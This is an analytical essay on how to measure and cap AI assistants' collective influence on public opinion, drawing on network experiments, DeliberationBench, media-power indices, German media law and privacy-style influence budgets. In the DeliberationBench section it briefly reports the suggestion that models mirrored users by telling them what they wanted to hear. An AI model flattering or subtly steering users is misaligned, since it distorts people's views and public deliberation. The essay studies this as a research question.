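Randomizing whole communities relies on influence being mostly local. *Optimal Design under Interference, Homophily, and Robustness Trade-offs* (2026) explains that putting close friends in the same group makes each group more like a population where everyone has the assistant or no one does. But friends resemble each other, which makes the estimate less precise. If the opinions of people in the same town have a correlation of 0.02, surveying 1,000 of them gives about the same precision as surveying 48 unrelated people. Liu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Estimating Treatment and Spillover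 Effects with the Ego-Cluster Experimental Design*, use smaller units, each made up of one person and their network neighbours. This gives an experiment more units, but friends of friends may then be in the other group, so the result relies more on a model of how influence spreads.

A developer could instead switch the assistant on and off for everyone. This avoids a contaminated control group but assumes that opinions adjust fully within each period. With λ = 0.2, alternating 20-week periods would recover nearly the whole effect. If λ is about 0.04, as the ten-month follow-up of persuasive conversations suggested, the same periods would recover only about 39 per cent.

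Outages are natural experiments, but most are far too short to show an effect on opinion. Researchers who use them must also assume that people without their usual assistant behave as if it had never existed, when many would wait for it to return or open a rival. A national ban can last long enough, but the researcher then needs another country whose opinions would have moved in parallel without the ban. Governments don't impose bans at random, and a ban may itself become a political issue that affects opinion.

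The table shows the result each design would give in the running example, where one step is a week and the true total effect is 0.05.

| Design | What it assumes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Randomize individuals, half of them users | Users don't influence non-users | 0.010 |
| Randomize towns, with 90 per cent of the weight people share out staying in their own town | Towns don't influence each other | 0.036 |
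| Switch access every 4 weeks | Opinions adjust within 4 weeks | 0.021 |
| One-week outage | Opinions adjust within a week, and nobody switches to a rival | 0.010 |
| One-year national ban | The comparison country would have moved in parallel, and nobody gets round the ban | 0.050 |
| Simulation with and without the assistant | The model is right | 0.050 |

In the first five rows, the estimate would be wrong in a different way if the city did not follow the Friedkin–Johnsen rule. A simulation's estimate would be only as accurate as its model, but a researcher can simulate the same population with and without the assistant for as long as necessary. Zhang and colleagues made this kind of comparison for recommendations of new contacts. Recommending friends of friends could make the number of contacts per person more equal at first and much less equal later. Some effects continued after the recommendations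 stopped, because the new ties had changed how the network grew. If assistants have similar lasting effects, switching one off would not restore the population that never had it.

### Checking estimates against a known answer

A gradual rollout gives researchers more information than a single comparison. Suppose the assistant first reaches a fifth of the city, and the average rises by 0.002 in the first week and another 0.0016 in the second. The second rise is 80 per cent of the first, so λ is 0.2 and the average will eventually rise by a total of 0.01. If the assistant reached the whole city, the total rise would be 0.05.

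In *Can We Validate Counterfactual Estimations in the Presence of General Network Interference?*, Shirani, Luo and colleagues (2025) develop a more flexible version. They divide the population into many subgroups, fit a range of equations for how average outcomes change from one period to the next, and keep the equation that best predicts outcomes in subgroups left out of the fitting. The method doesn't require knowing who influences whom, but it requires the mechanism of influence to keep the same basic form over time.

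They tested the new method in six simulated settings where they could calculate the true answer. One modelled the spread of an opinion through three regional networks from the social media site Pokec, with between 3,366 and 42,971 users. People were more likely to adopt the opinion if more of their neighbours held it, and a campaign promoting it reached no users at first, then 20, 40 and 60 per cent of them. The task was to estimate the effect of reaching everyone compared with reaching no one. On all three networks, the two standard estimators had trouble identifying even the direction of the effect, while the new method came closer to the true answer and varied less between runs.

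This is encouraging, but the researchers knew the true answer only because they had written the rules. In a real city, they could check the method's predictions only at levels of use that had occurred. If two camps would merge only once 80 per cent of people used the assistant, data from a rollout to 60 per cent might show no sign of it. Measuring opinions is also harder than counting clicks. If opinions have a standard deviation of 0.25, a survey of 10,000 people has a standard error of 0.0025, which is more than the whole first-week rise in the example.

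### Four baselines for the same assistant

An outage and a simulation may also measure different effects, because people turn to other sources during an outage and a simulation may not include any. Whether an assistant meets a limit on its influence can depend on which alternative it is compared with.

Suppose everyone in the city uses the road-charge assistant, which pushes opinions up by 0.01 a week, with 0.007 coming from accurate facts about pollution and traffic and 0.003 from the favourable order and wording. The average would stay at 0.50 with no information on the subject, and it settles at 0.55 with the assistant. Suppose also that the newspapers and websites people would otherwise have used push opinions up by 0.008 a week, and that informed deliberation would bring the average to 0.58. The collective specification allows a difference of 0.02 in either direction.

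| Baseline | Average under the baseline | Difference with the assistant | Meets the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant, and nothing in its place | 0.500 | +0.050 | No |
| The sources people would have used instead | 0.540 | +0.010 | Yes |
| The same assistant without the favourable order and wording | 0.535 | +0.015 | Yes |
| The views people would reach after informed deliberation | 0.580 | −0.030 | No |

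The baseline with no assistant is the easiest to define, but using it means counting learning as a harm. Even an assistant that gave only accurate information would fail to meet the limit, with a difference of 0.035.

Comparing an assistant with the sources people would have used instead comes closest to measuring the practical consequences of releasing it. But the worse those sources are, the weaker the standard becomes. If residents would otherwise have read campaign leaflets that raised their opinions by 0.012 a week, an assistant that raised them by the same amount would show no effect. Once most people use assistants, the alternative to one assistant is usually another, so if they all lean the same way, the comparison won't detect that lean in any of them.

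Removing only the assistant's bias isolates something the developer controls. The economist Andrea Prat uses a similar baseline, unbiased reporting, to measure the power of news organizations. But somebody has to decide what an unbiased answer contains, and two careful editors could disagree about whether the effect on low-paid drivers belongs in the first paragraph or the last.

In this example, the assistant moves people toward the deliberative baseline but not far enough, so removing its bias would widen the gap from 0.030 to 0.045. A developer could meet the limit by making the answers more one-sided. Matching the deliberative baseline is therefore not sufficient evidence that an assistant treats its users well.

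### DeliberationBench

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) contains the most developed version of the deliberative baseline. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens state their views, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issue in small groups, question experts and then state their views again. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, propose that an AI system should influence a user much as taking part in such a poll would. People who disagree about the road charge might still agree that a deliberative poll is a fair way to form a view on it.

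*DeliberationBench* uses four American polls from 2019 to 2023, with 2,460 participants in total. They covered 65 proposals on taxes, benefits, voting, climate and the design of AI chatbots. For the new experiment, 4,088 Americans gave their views on proposals from one topic, talked to one of six models and gave their views again. Three quarters discussed the topic and the rest, the control group, discussed travel. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. According to its supplement, the researchers wanted to test the models' default behaviour, so the only instruction they gave the models in the policy discussions was not to reveal their name or maker.

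Conversations lasted ten minutes on average. Individual views moved by 0.94 points out of 10 on the questions about American politics and by 1.30 on those about chatbots. These figures don't estimate δ, because they count movement in both directions and probably include some inconsistency from people answering the same question twice.

Across proposals, the average shifts after talking to a model correlated positively with the shifts in the deliberative polls, both for American politics (p = 0.02) and for chatbots (p = 0.01). The control group showed no such association (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26). This is good evidence that discussing a topic with these models tends to move people in the same direction as deliberation, but it doesn't establish that the shifts are the same size. If deliberation moved opinion on three proposals by 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, and an assistant moved it by 0.10, 0.20 and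 0.30, the correlation would be perfect even though the assistant far exceeded a limit of 0.02. Kroner Dale and colleagues say a correlation of one is not the goal, but they would worry about a correlation of zero or below.

The standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 points in the deliberative polls, but after conversations with the models it rose by 0.11 on American politics and by 0.10 on chatbots. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls and hardly changed with the models. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which would be a form of mirroring, but they didn't test this. The evidence that the models increased the spread is weak, because the difference from the control group was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Still, an assistant could have the same effect as deliberation on the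 average opinion but a different effect on polarization, so a specification needs to apply its baseline to each property separately.

The six models had similar effects, with no significant differences after correction for multiple tests. Only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could have missed fairly large differences. If the similarity is real, comparing one model with another would reveal almost nothing about their shared influence.

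### Objections to deliberation as the standard

Hewitt and colleagues raise several objections to their own benchmark. Experts choose the briefing materials, and no choice is free of bias. The ideal comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data are American. Polls go out of date, which is why the benchmark leaves out immigration. An assistant might even inform people better than the poll did, in which case the benchmark would penalize the assistant for the improvement. Kroner Dale and colleagues add that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty arguments, and that a different sample of citizens might have changed their minds differently.

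Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, give reasons to take that last concern seriously. They studied two large deliberative polls, including the 2023 forum that supplied the benchmark's questions on chatbots. People who answered the survey twice, without deliberating, consistently moved closer together in their views. A fall in spread after deliberation may therefore come partly from answering again. Among people who deliberated, the spread rose on some issues and fell on others. They also cite a review of 80 papers, in which about half found that deliberation increased polarization and about half found that it reduced it.

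Deliberation's one consistent effect was to change who agreed with whom. On 97 per cent of questions in one poll and 93 per cent in the other, the ranking of participants from most opposed to most in favour changed more than it did among people who only took the surveys. An assistant could produce the same average and spread of opinion as deliberation without causing any of this reconsideration.

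In a third event, with 617 people in 116 groups, a group's opinion tended to move towards the position its members had voiced more support for, especially if they justified it well. Introducing new arguments didn't strengthen this relationship. The data are observational, but they suggest that the result of deliberation depends partly on who is in the group. Averaging over many groups reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since the same majority view may dominate most of them. Deliberation seems more useful as a warning test than as the baseline for a limit as tight as 0.02. The test would prompt an investigation when an assistant moves people in the opposite direction from deliberation.

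### Several assistants at once

Even with an agreed baseline, a regulator may have to divide one total effect among several developers. This is easy in the Friedkin–Johnsen model with constant pushes, because the effects add. If six assistants each serve a sixth of the city and push their users by 0.01, each moves the city's average by about 0.008, for a total of 0.05. If the regulator limited each developer's contribution to 0.02, all six would comply even though the average moved by two and a half times that amount, so the limit has to apply to the total.

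The effects of individual assistants don't add in bounded-confidence models. Take two people at 0.40 and 0.605 with ε = 0.2, and two assistants that each push the first person up by 0.003. It takes both pushes to bring the two people within range, and both people then end at 0.5055. With only one assistant, the first person would have ended at 0.403, which is 0.1025 lower. Adding this difference for each assistant gives 0.205, almost twice the first person's actual shift of 0.1055.

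With pushes of 0.01, by contrast, either assistant alone is enough to bring the two people together, so removing one lowers the first person's final opinion by only 0.005. Each developer could truthfully claim that its assistant made almost no difference, although the two together moved this person's opinion by 0.1125.

One solution is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result. Each assistant's share is the average change it causes when the assistants are added one at a time, taken over every possible order. In each example, both assistants receive half of the shift, and the shares always sum to the total. For six assistants, an analyst would have to simulate all 64 combinations, including the one with none. The shares would depend on the model and the baseline, and equal shares wouldn't mean that either developer could have prevented the effect. Either could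 have prevented the merger by withdrawing when the pushes were smaller, but neither could have done so alone when they were larger.

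## Limiting one source's share of influence

Dividing a shared effect among developers requires a model, a baseline and a simulation of every combination of assistants. A simpler rule would cap any single source's share of influence over what a population comes to believe, whatever that source says. An assistant that praises the road charge and one that attacks it would face the same limit, so nobody would have to decide what an unbiased answer contains or where informed deliberation would have led.

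The Friedkin–Johnsen model gives this cap an exact meaning. Suppose everyone has stubbornness λ, gives an assistant a fraction c of the weight they share out, and divides the rest among people in a balanced network. If the assistant's opinion never changes, its share of the settled average is

s = (1 − λ)c / [λ + (1 − λ)c],

and people's starting opinions supply the remainder. With λ = 0.2 and c = 0.10, s is 0.29. With λ = 0 it is 1 for any positive c, which is the plain DeGroot result for a fixed source. Moving the assistant's opinion from 0 to 1 moves the average by s, so no opinion it could express would shift the average by more than that. If people don't listen to one another, the assistant also shrinks every difference of opinion by the fraction s. A cap of 10 per cent would then preserve 81 per cent of the variance, just enough to meet the limit on homogenization.

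### Why the largest weight matters for accuracy

The best-known argument for dispersed influence is the 2010 theorem by Golub and Jackson about when a large crowd of averaging people learns the truth. Suppose each person starts with the true value plus an independent error, with standard deviation σ. The group's final opinion is a weighted average of these starting opinions, so the variance of its error is

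σ²(p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²),

where the p's are the influence weights. Let m be the largest of them. The sum of squares is at least m², because it includes that term, and at most m, because the weights sum to 1 and none exceeds m. The error therefore disappears as the crowd grows if m tends to zero, and persists if m does not.

The table gives the typical error of the final opinion when each person's own error is 0.2.

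| Influence weights | 1,000 people | 1,000,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for everyone | 0.006 | 0.0002 |
| 0.30 for one person, equal for the rest | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| 0.05 for each of 20 people, none for the rest | 0.045 | 0.045 |

A fixed cap achieves less than the theorem might suggest. In the last row, every weight respects a cap of 5 per cent, but adding people doesn't reduce the error. A cap of m guarantees only that the error is at most σ√m, so guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 here would take a cap of 0.25 per cent. Golub calls the obstacle a "prominent" group, one that keeps a minimum total influence over everyone else, directly or through others, however large the population becomes. A crowd fails to learn the truth if such a group exists and its size stays bounded.

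*Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) tested the effect of centralization in experiments with people. Participants estimated quantities, saw the average estimate of their contacts and revised their own. In decentralized networks, where everyone had the same number of contacts, the group's average became more accurate. In networks built around one central person, that person's estimate dominated and the group's error was more likely to grow. If everyone in the decentralized networks had moved the same fraction of the way toward their contacts' average, the group's average would not have changed. It improved because people with accurate estimates revised them less, which gave them more influence. Unequal influence can therefore help a group if the more accurate people have more of it.

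### Attention, influence and the power to move people

A regulator would have to choose whether to cap a source's attention share or its influence weight. Attention share is the fraction of a person's attention to news and information that goes to the source, averaged over the population. Influence weight is the source's share of the final opinion in an averaging model, or s in the Friedkin–Johnsen version above.

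Performative power measures how far a firm could move people by changing its own conduct. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner introduced it in *Performative Power* (2022) as a way to assess the power of digital platforms without first defining a market. Applied to opinions, it is

P = max over f of the average of E|x_i(f) − x_i|,

where x_i is person i's opinion under the firm's current conduct, x_i(f) is their opinion if the firm adopts conduct f instead, and E is the expected value. The maximum covers everything the firm could feasibly do. Because the formula averages the distance each person moves, movements in opposite directions don't cancel.

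These quantities can differ widely, as four hypothetical sources show:

| Source | Attention share | Influence weight | Performative power |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant, now at 0.5, that gets 1 per cent of everyone's attention and of the weight they share out, with λ = 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| A columnist whom everyone reads for amusement and nobody believes | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| An assistant that gets 10 per cent of attention and weight, with λ = 0.2, but whose users would switch to an identical rival if its opinion moved by more than 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.006 |
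| An assistant that echoes each user exactly but could exaggerate enough to move everyone outwards by 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 |

The assistant in the first row gains so much influence because people are only weakly attached to their starting opinions, so its small weekly pull builds up. The echoing assistant has no opinion of its own and therefore no influence weight, so a cap on influence weight would not restrict it even if it were about to polarize its users.

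Attention share is the easiest to measure, since researchers can survey people about what they use. Measuring influence weight requires knowing who listens to whom. A firm could estimate part of its performative power by changing its assistant's answers for a random sample of users, but the trial would not measure how those users then influenced others.

### Prat's index of media power

Economists have already used attention shares to estimate how much a news organization could sway an election. Prat (2018), in *Media Power*, defines an organization's power as its ability to make voters choose differently than they would under unbiased reporting. Nobody can know in advance how voters would react to a manipulative owner, so he calculates an upper bound on that power. His worst case assumes that the owner cares only about electing one candidate and will sacrifice profit and reputation to do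 it, and that voters neither notice the bias nor switch to another source.

Kennedy and Prat, in *Where do people get their news?*, derive the simplest version. Suppose candidate B would win a share v of the vote under unbiased reporting, and the organization has an attention share a. Manipulation delivers that share of the electorate to A, so B's vote falls to (1 − a)v. The result is a tie if v = 1/[2(1 − a)]. The power index is the lead that B would otherwise have had:

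2v − 1 = a/(1 − a).

In one example, six sources each reach a third of voters. One television channel is its viewers' only source, so its attention share is 1/3 and its power is 1/2, enough to turn a 75–25 defeat into a tie. A second channel's viewers divide their attention equally between it and a newspaper. This second channel has an attention share of 1/6 and a power of 1/5, enough to overturn a 60–40 result. A source with half of all attention could win any election.

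By the same arithmetic, the number of users is a poor guide to an assistant's power. An assistant that is the only source for a fifth of voters has an attention share of 0.20 and a power of 0.25. An assistant that four fifths of voters use alongside seven other sources has an attention share of 0.10 and a power of 0.11.

For the United States, the working-paper version of *Media Power* (Prat, 2015) uses a 2012 telephone survey of about 3,000 people. News Corp, the owner of Fox News, had an index of 0.22, Comcast 0.15 and Time Warner 0.12, assuming that each voter remembers one news item. Voters who remember many items follow the majority of them, which can help a manipulator. For example, if a biased source supplies a quarter of the items, all favouring A, most of the items favour A unless more than two thirds of the honest ones favour B. Using whichever assumption is worse for each group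 of voters raises News Corp's index to 0.42.

Estimates based on observed effects are much lower. An earlier study found that the arrival of Fox News on local cable raised the Republican vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. Prat calculates that this effect is consistent with only 8.5 per cent of voters being naive, meaning that they take biased news at face value. With that share of naive voters, News Corp's index falls to about 0.016, which would still let it swing roughly one presidential election in ten. But he also cites a later study whose results would raise the index for Fox News alone from 0.014 to at least 0.087. The worst-case figures are therefore useful as bounds but not as forecasts.

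Kennedy and Prat applied the index to a 2017 survey of more than 72,000 people in 36 countries. The most powerful organization in each country had an attention share of at least 8 per cent, and about 12 per cent in the average country. The BBC's attention share was 25 per cent, and its index was 0.34. In the United States, Facebook reached more people than News Corp, but its attention share was only a little over half as large because its users followed more sources. If a quarter of voters were naive, every country would have at least one organization able to swing 1 per cent of the vote.

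The survey recorded which sources people had used in the past week but not for how long. Kennedy and Prat also point out that it misses people who hear the news from friends. They count news aggregators as separate sources because an aggregator could change its algorithm to favour certain stories. An assistant that summarizes other people's reporting could be counted as a source for the same reason.

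In *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Prat proposes using a threshold on attention share to trigger reviews of media mergers. British regulators used similar figures to assess 21st Century Fox's attempt to buy Sky. Sky had about 6 per cent of attention, and News Corp, which the Murdoch family also controlled, had about 3 per cent. The competition authority recommended allowing the deal only if Fox sold Sky News. But merger reviews would not cover an AI assistant that grew only by attracting users.

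### The 30 per cent threshold in German law

Germany has a rule that also applies to growth without mergers. The Medienstaatsvertrag, a joint treaty through which the federal states regulate broadcasting, lets a company run any number of national television channels unless it gains "vorherrschende Meinungsmacht", or dominant power over opinion (*§ 60 Sicherung der Meinungsvielfalt im Fernsehen*, "Safeguarding diversity of opinion in television"). The law presumes dominance if the company's channels reach an average audience share of 30 per cent over a year. The threshold is 25 per cent if the company also dominates a related media market, or if its activities as a whole give it as much influence over opinion as a 30 per cent share of television would.

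A company above the threshold can't obtain licences for more channels or approval to buy stakes in other broadcasters. The KEK, a commission that monitors media concentration, then discusses remedies with the company. It can sell holdings, reduce its position in related markets or take measures to protect diversity, such as giving airtime to independent producers. If they reach no agreement, the authorities must revoke licences without compensation until the dominance ends. A weaker duty applies at a much lower audience share. A general-interest or news channel that reaches 10 per cent must give airtime to independent third parties within six months.

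This cap is already in use and doesn't require officials to judge a broadcaster's opinions, but it is looser than it may appear. If audience share were the same as attention share, an organization just below 30 per cent could overturn a lead of almost 43 percentage points in Prat's worst case. Audience share also counts people watching films and football. And the rule covers only private providers of national television, as Media Ownership Monitor's *Rechtliche Bestandsaufnahme MOM Deutschland* explains, so it doesn't apply to a company that offers only an assistant.

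That may change, because the states are consulting on a new treaty that includes a comprehensive reform of media concentration law, according to taz's *Staatsvertrag zu KI-Plattformen*. dpa-AFX's *Neue Medienwelt, neue Regeln* (2026) reports that the draft creates a category for AI systems that generate personalized content from other providers' journalism, and sets transparency rules for them. *Digitaler Medien-Staatsvertrag Teil 2* (2026), from the less established outlet Coinzeitung, describes the draft as extending concentration law to the whole market for opinion, including AI providers. The states have not agreed on a final text.

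### Several assistants with the same lean

Suppose a regulator caps each source's influence weight at 5 per cent, and six assistants each have exactly that weight. The remaining 70 per cent is spread evenly over a very large crowd. If the assistants' errors are independent and typically 0.2, the final opinion has a typical error of 0.024. If all six make the same error, the typical error is 0.06, the same as for one source with a weight of 0.30. In Prat's worst case, one assistant with 5 per cent of attention could overturn a lead of 5 points, while six that favoured the same candidate could together overturn a lead of 43 points.

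When many people rely on the same system, or on systems that fail in the same way, computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture. A regulator could count all the products that run on one company's model as a single source. Competing models that resemble one another are harder to deal with, and the DeliberationBench experiment found no significant differences between the effects of six such models. Prat considers treating like-minded media owners as one source. This is mathematically easy, but he calls deciding who belongs in the group difficult and subjective, so he uses ownership instead.

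A regulator could ask every assistant the same questions and group those whose answers lean in the same direction, without needing to know which answers were right. But this would also group assistants that all gave the correct figure for the road charge, so the cap would penalize them for agreeing on a correct answer.

### An accurate source with great influence

A cap can also make a population less accurate. In the earlier case, residents' errors about the traffic reduction had a correlation of 0.1, and their average had a typical error of about 0.063. If an assistant has an independent error of only 0.02, the best combination gives it a weight of 0.91 and reduces the final error to 0.019. If the assistant's weight is capped at 10 per cent, the final error is 0.057, three times as large.

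The cap guards against the assistant becoming less accurate. If a faulty update or an owner's instructions raised its typical error to 0.2, the final error would be 0.18 with a weight of 0.91 but only 0.06 under the cap. The cap lowers average squared error if the assistant is in this worse state more than about 9 per cent of the time. The cap is easier to defend on questions that depend on values, because there is no agreed measure of accuracy that it could reduce.

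The same problem arises with news organizations. A 20 per cent cap on attention share would apply to the BBC before any commercial rival in Britain. Kennedy and Prat report that some people regard public broadcasters as independent and pluralistic, while others think governments capture them easily. Exempting trusted institutions would require the kind of judgement the cap was meant to avoid.

### A small source heard by central people

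Suppose an assistant has one user, a columnist with 1,000 readers. The columnist and her readers each put a weight of λ = 0.2 on their own starting opinion and share out the rest. The columnist gives half of what she shares out to the assistant and half to her readers' average opinion. The readers give 30 per cent of theirs to the columnist and divide the rest equally among themselves. The assistant then supplies 28 per cent of the readers' average settled opinion, the columnist's starting opinion supplies 14 per cent, and the readers' starting opinions supply 58 per cent.

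If attention follows the same proportions, the assistant's attention share is 0.0005, because only one person in 1,001 uses it. Any realistic cap on attention would be too high to affect it, whereas a cap on influence weight would limit it if the regulator knew that the columnist used the assistant and how much her readers relied on her.

A partial solution is to count the attention that reaches the assistant through one other person. The readers give 0.3 of their attention to the columnist, who gives half of hers to the assistant, so the assistant indirectly receives 0.15 of theirs. This is only about half the assistant's actual influence, because it leaves out the readers' effect on one another and the build-up over time. But the regulator could calculate it without mapping the whole network, by surveying what the public reads and asking journalists, officials and other people with large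 audiences which assistants they use.

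## Dividing a collective limit among users and exchanges

A cap on influence weight describes a population, but a developer controls only its assistant's answers. To constrain the developer, a collective limit has to become an influence budget, calculated from how much the population is allowed to change.

### Working backwards from the average

In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a constant push δ shifts everyone by δ/λ in the long run. If the average may move by at most 0.02 and λ is 0.2, then δ may be at most 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004 per user per week. If a user has 20 exchanges on the subject each week and their effects add, each exchange may contribute at most 0.0002.

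Few people would ask about a road charge 20 times a week, and the push allowed per exchange is larger if they ask less often. The table gives the largest push per exchange that keeps the shift within 0.02. The last column uses roughly the level of stubbornness suggested by the ten-month follow-up of persuasive conversations.

| Exchanges on the subject per user | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
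| 20 a week | 0.0002 | 0.00004 |
| 1 a week | 0.004 | 0.0008 |
| 1 a month | 0.017 | 0.0035 |

Shu and colleagues measured a shift of 0.025 after two ordinary summaries, which is larger than every figure in the table. With λ = 0.04, shifts of that size would stay within the limit only if each user experienced no more than one about every 31 weeks.

The cap has to apply to each user, not just to the average push. Suppose again that a columnist has 1,000 readers, but that the assistant pushes her directly and all the weight she gives to other people's opinions goes to her readers' average. If the assistant pushes only her, by 0.10 a week, the average push is 0.0001, a fortieth of the budget, but her readers' average opinion rises by 0.097, nearly five times the limit. Pushing her affects that average as much as pushing 240 readers by the same amount, so a budget based on averages would have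 to count her 240 times.

A cap of 0.004 on every user avoids this without anyone having to map the network. If the person who has shifted most has shifted by s, the people they listen to have shifted by at most s, so s is at most (1 − λ)s + δ, and therefore at most δ/λ. This holds for any influence matrix, balanced or not. The drawback is that the cap restricts pushes on people with few listeners as tightly as pushes on the columnist.

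### Auditing a push too small to detect

To compare users with non-users, a trial needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

people in each group, where σ is the standard deviation of opinions. The two constants correspond to a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. With σ = 0.25 and δ = 0.0002, n is about 24.5 million. Asking people for their opinions beforehand helps, but even if the earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.9, each group would still need about 4.7 million people. Nobody could enforce the budget by testing single exchanges on users.

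An auditor can instead pool the assistant's outputs. Suppose reviewers score each answer's lean from −1 to 1, and trials with deliberately one-sided answers have shown that readers' opinions move by a twentieth of the lean. A push of 0.0002 then corresponds to an average lean of 0.004. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the auditor needs about 4,900 answers to detect that lean with the same error rates.

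This is practical, but it assumes that a lean's effect on readers is proportional to its size, even when the lean is slight, which no feasible trial could confirm. The reviewers' own bias is a bigger problem because it doesn't average out. If they all misplace the neutral point by 0.004, they will either miss the whole lean or report one that doesn't exist. Comparing two versions of the same assistant mostly avoids this, since the reviewers' bias affects both scores, but it only shows which version leans more.

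### Errors that cancel and errors that add

The budget assumes that all 20 pushes point the same way. N pushes of size e in the same direction add up to Ne, but if their directions are random and independent, their sum is typically about e√N in size. Twenty pushes of 0.0002 therefore add up to 0.004 when aligned, but typically to about 0.0009 when random.

The difference is far greater across a population, where independent errors of almost any size barely move the average. With a million users and λ = 0.2, the common lean moves the average by 0.02 in the long run, while independent errors of the same size typically move it by no more than about 0.0000015.

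But the same model answers everyone, so its errors on the same question are unlikely to be independent. If any two users' errors have a correlation of just 0.01, the typical error in the average over a million users is 100 times larger than it would be with no correlation. Developers can reduce some of this dependence. For example, if putting the benefits before the costs makes readers slightly more favourable, the assistant could choose the order at random for each user, so that the resulting errors cancel across users instead of all favouring the same side.

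Such errors still affect individuals. If each of the 20 weekly pushes had a random sign and a size of 0.01, a user who talked to nobody would typically end up about 0.075 away from the opinion they would otherwise have held. A specification that protects individuals from arbitrary change therefore needs a separate cap on the size of errors, whatever their direction.

### Mirroring within a budget for the mean

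A limit on the average push does not limit polarization. Suppose half the city is at 0.3 and half at 0.7, people listen only to their own side, and a mirroring assistant pushes each side outwards by 0.004 a week. With λ = 0.2, the sides move to 0.28 and 0.72. With pushes of 0.04 a week, they would move to 0.10 and 0.90. The average push is zero in both cases because the opposite pushes cancel.

The cap on each user does limit how far apart the camps can move, since neither can move by more than 0.02. A more targeted rule would limit how strongly the push depends on the user's opinion. If the assistant pushes each user outwards by a fraction g of their current distance from 0.5, and each camp talks only to itself, the gap between the camps grows by a factor of λ/(λ − g). To keep the gap from growing by more than a tenth, g must be at most λ/11, or about 0.018 here. Once g reaches λ, the camps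 keep moving until they reach the ends of the scale. To check this rule, an auditor has to compare how the assistant's answers lean when users appear to hold different views.

### The privacy budget

Privacy researchers have a similar accounting problem. Differential privacy protects people in a database by adding random noise to published results, so that one person's data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^a, where a is the privacy loss. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, gives the example of an employer who is told only how many employees are getting pre-natal care. If the count rises on the day a new employee starts, the employer can combine these two innocuous facts to infer that the new employee is pregnant.

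Composition rules limit the total loss from many results. Under the basic rule, losses add, so k results with a loss of a each have a total loss of at most ka. A designer with a fixed total can divide it by k, just as 0.004 divided by 20 gives 0.0002. If the designer accepts a small probability p that the guarantee fails, Steinke derives a bound of

a√(2k ln(1/p)) + a²k/2.

For 1,000 results with a loss of 0.01 each and p equal to one in a million, this reduces the bound from 10 to about 1.7. *Advanced Composition* (Smith, 2025) summarizes the improvement by saying that the bound grows with the square root of the number of stages. The loss from each result is partly random, so the losses partly cancel, as errors of random sign do. The last term grows in proportion to k, as a shared bias would, and eventually exceeds the rest of the bound.

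Dwork points out in *Differential privacy* that loose bounds make designers too cautious and waste much of the data's usefulness. Similarly, an influence budget that counted every error as part of a shared bias would rule out many harmless answers.

Lecture slides from OpenDP, a privacy software project, describe a filter that deducts each query's loss from a budget and refuses any query whose loss would exceed what is left. An assistant could likewise stop discussing the road charge with a user whose budget had run out. But refusing also has an effect, because the user might turn to a campaign leaflet instead.

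The comparison with privacy budgets has limits. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2015) proves a guarantee that holds for every privacy mechanism, even when people choose each query after seeing earlier answers. That guarantee depends only on algorithms the designer controls, while an influence budget depends on people's stubbornness and how they respond to one another, which are outside any developer's control.

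Privacy loss is also permanent, because nobody can take back information once it is out. Opinion shifts fade, so a budget of 0.004 can renew every week. But if a seventh of each push permanently changed people's starting opinions, which is also consistent with the follow-up data, the permanent part alone would reach 0.02 after 35 weeks. The assistant would then need a lifetime budget, as in privacy.

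### Assume–guarantee contracts

Engineers who build a system from many suppliers' parts often write a contract for each part. The contract lists assumptions about the part's surroundings and what the supplier guarantees if those assumptions hold. For example, a brake supplier might guarantee a stopping distance if hydraulic pressure stays above a certain level. The engineers then check that the contracts for the other parts guarantee that pressure, and that all the guarantees together imply that the whole car is safe.

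A contract for an assistant could guarantee a push of at most 0.004 per user per week, assuming that λ is at least 0.2, that people change their opinions as in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, and that no other assistant pushes the same users. Together, these terms limit the shift in opinion to 0.02. If λ turned out to be 0.04, the shift could reach 0.10 even though the developer had met its guarantee. The fault would lie with whoever had accepted the assumption about λ, so it would be clear what to revise.

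Contracts between developers can become circular if each promises to stay within its budget only as long as the others do. All of them could then exceed their budgets without breaking a promise. Engineers avoid this by requiring each developer to comply in a given week if the others complied in every earlier week. If all of them comply in the first week, they must then comply in every later week.

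The assumptions about people are harder to secure. A pressure sensor can alert a driver when an assumption behind the brake's design fails, but nobody guarantees that a population will stay as stubborn as assumed, and the surveys that would detect a change take months.

### Whether one exchange can breach a collective duty

A developer might argue that no single exchange can be wrong, since no user could notice a shift of 0.0002. Philosophers call this the no-difference argument. A standard test case comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and is restated in McMahan's *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* (2021). Each of a thousand people presses a button that gives an imperceptible electric shock to each of a thousand victims, and together the shocks put every victim in agony for eight hours. Parfit thought each of these "harmless torturers" acts as wrongly as someone who gives all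 thousand shocks to one victim. He offered two explanations. Either an imperceptible worsening of pain is a real harm, so each torturer inflicts a great deal of harm in total, or each act is wrong because of what the group does together.

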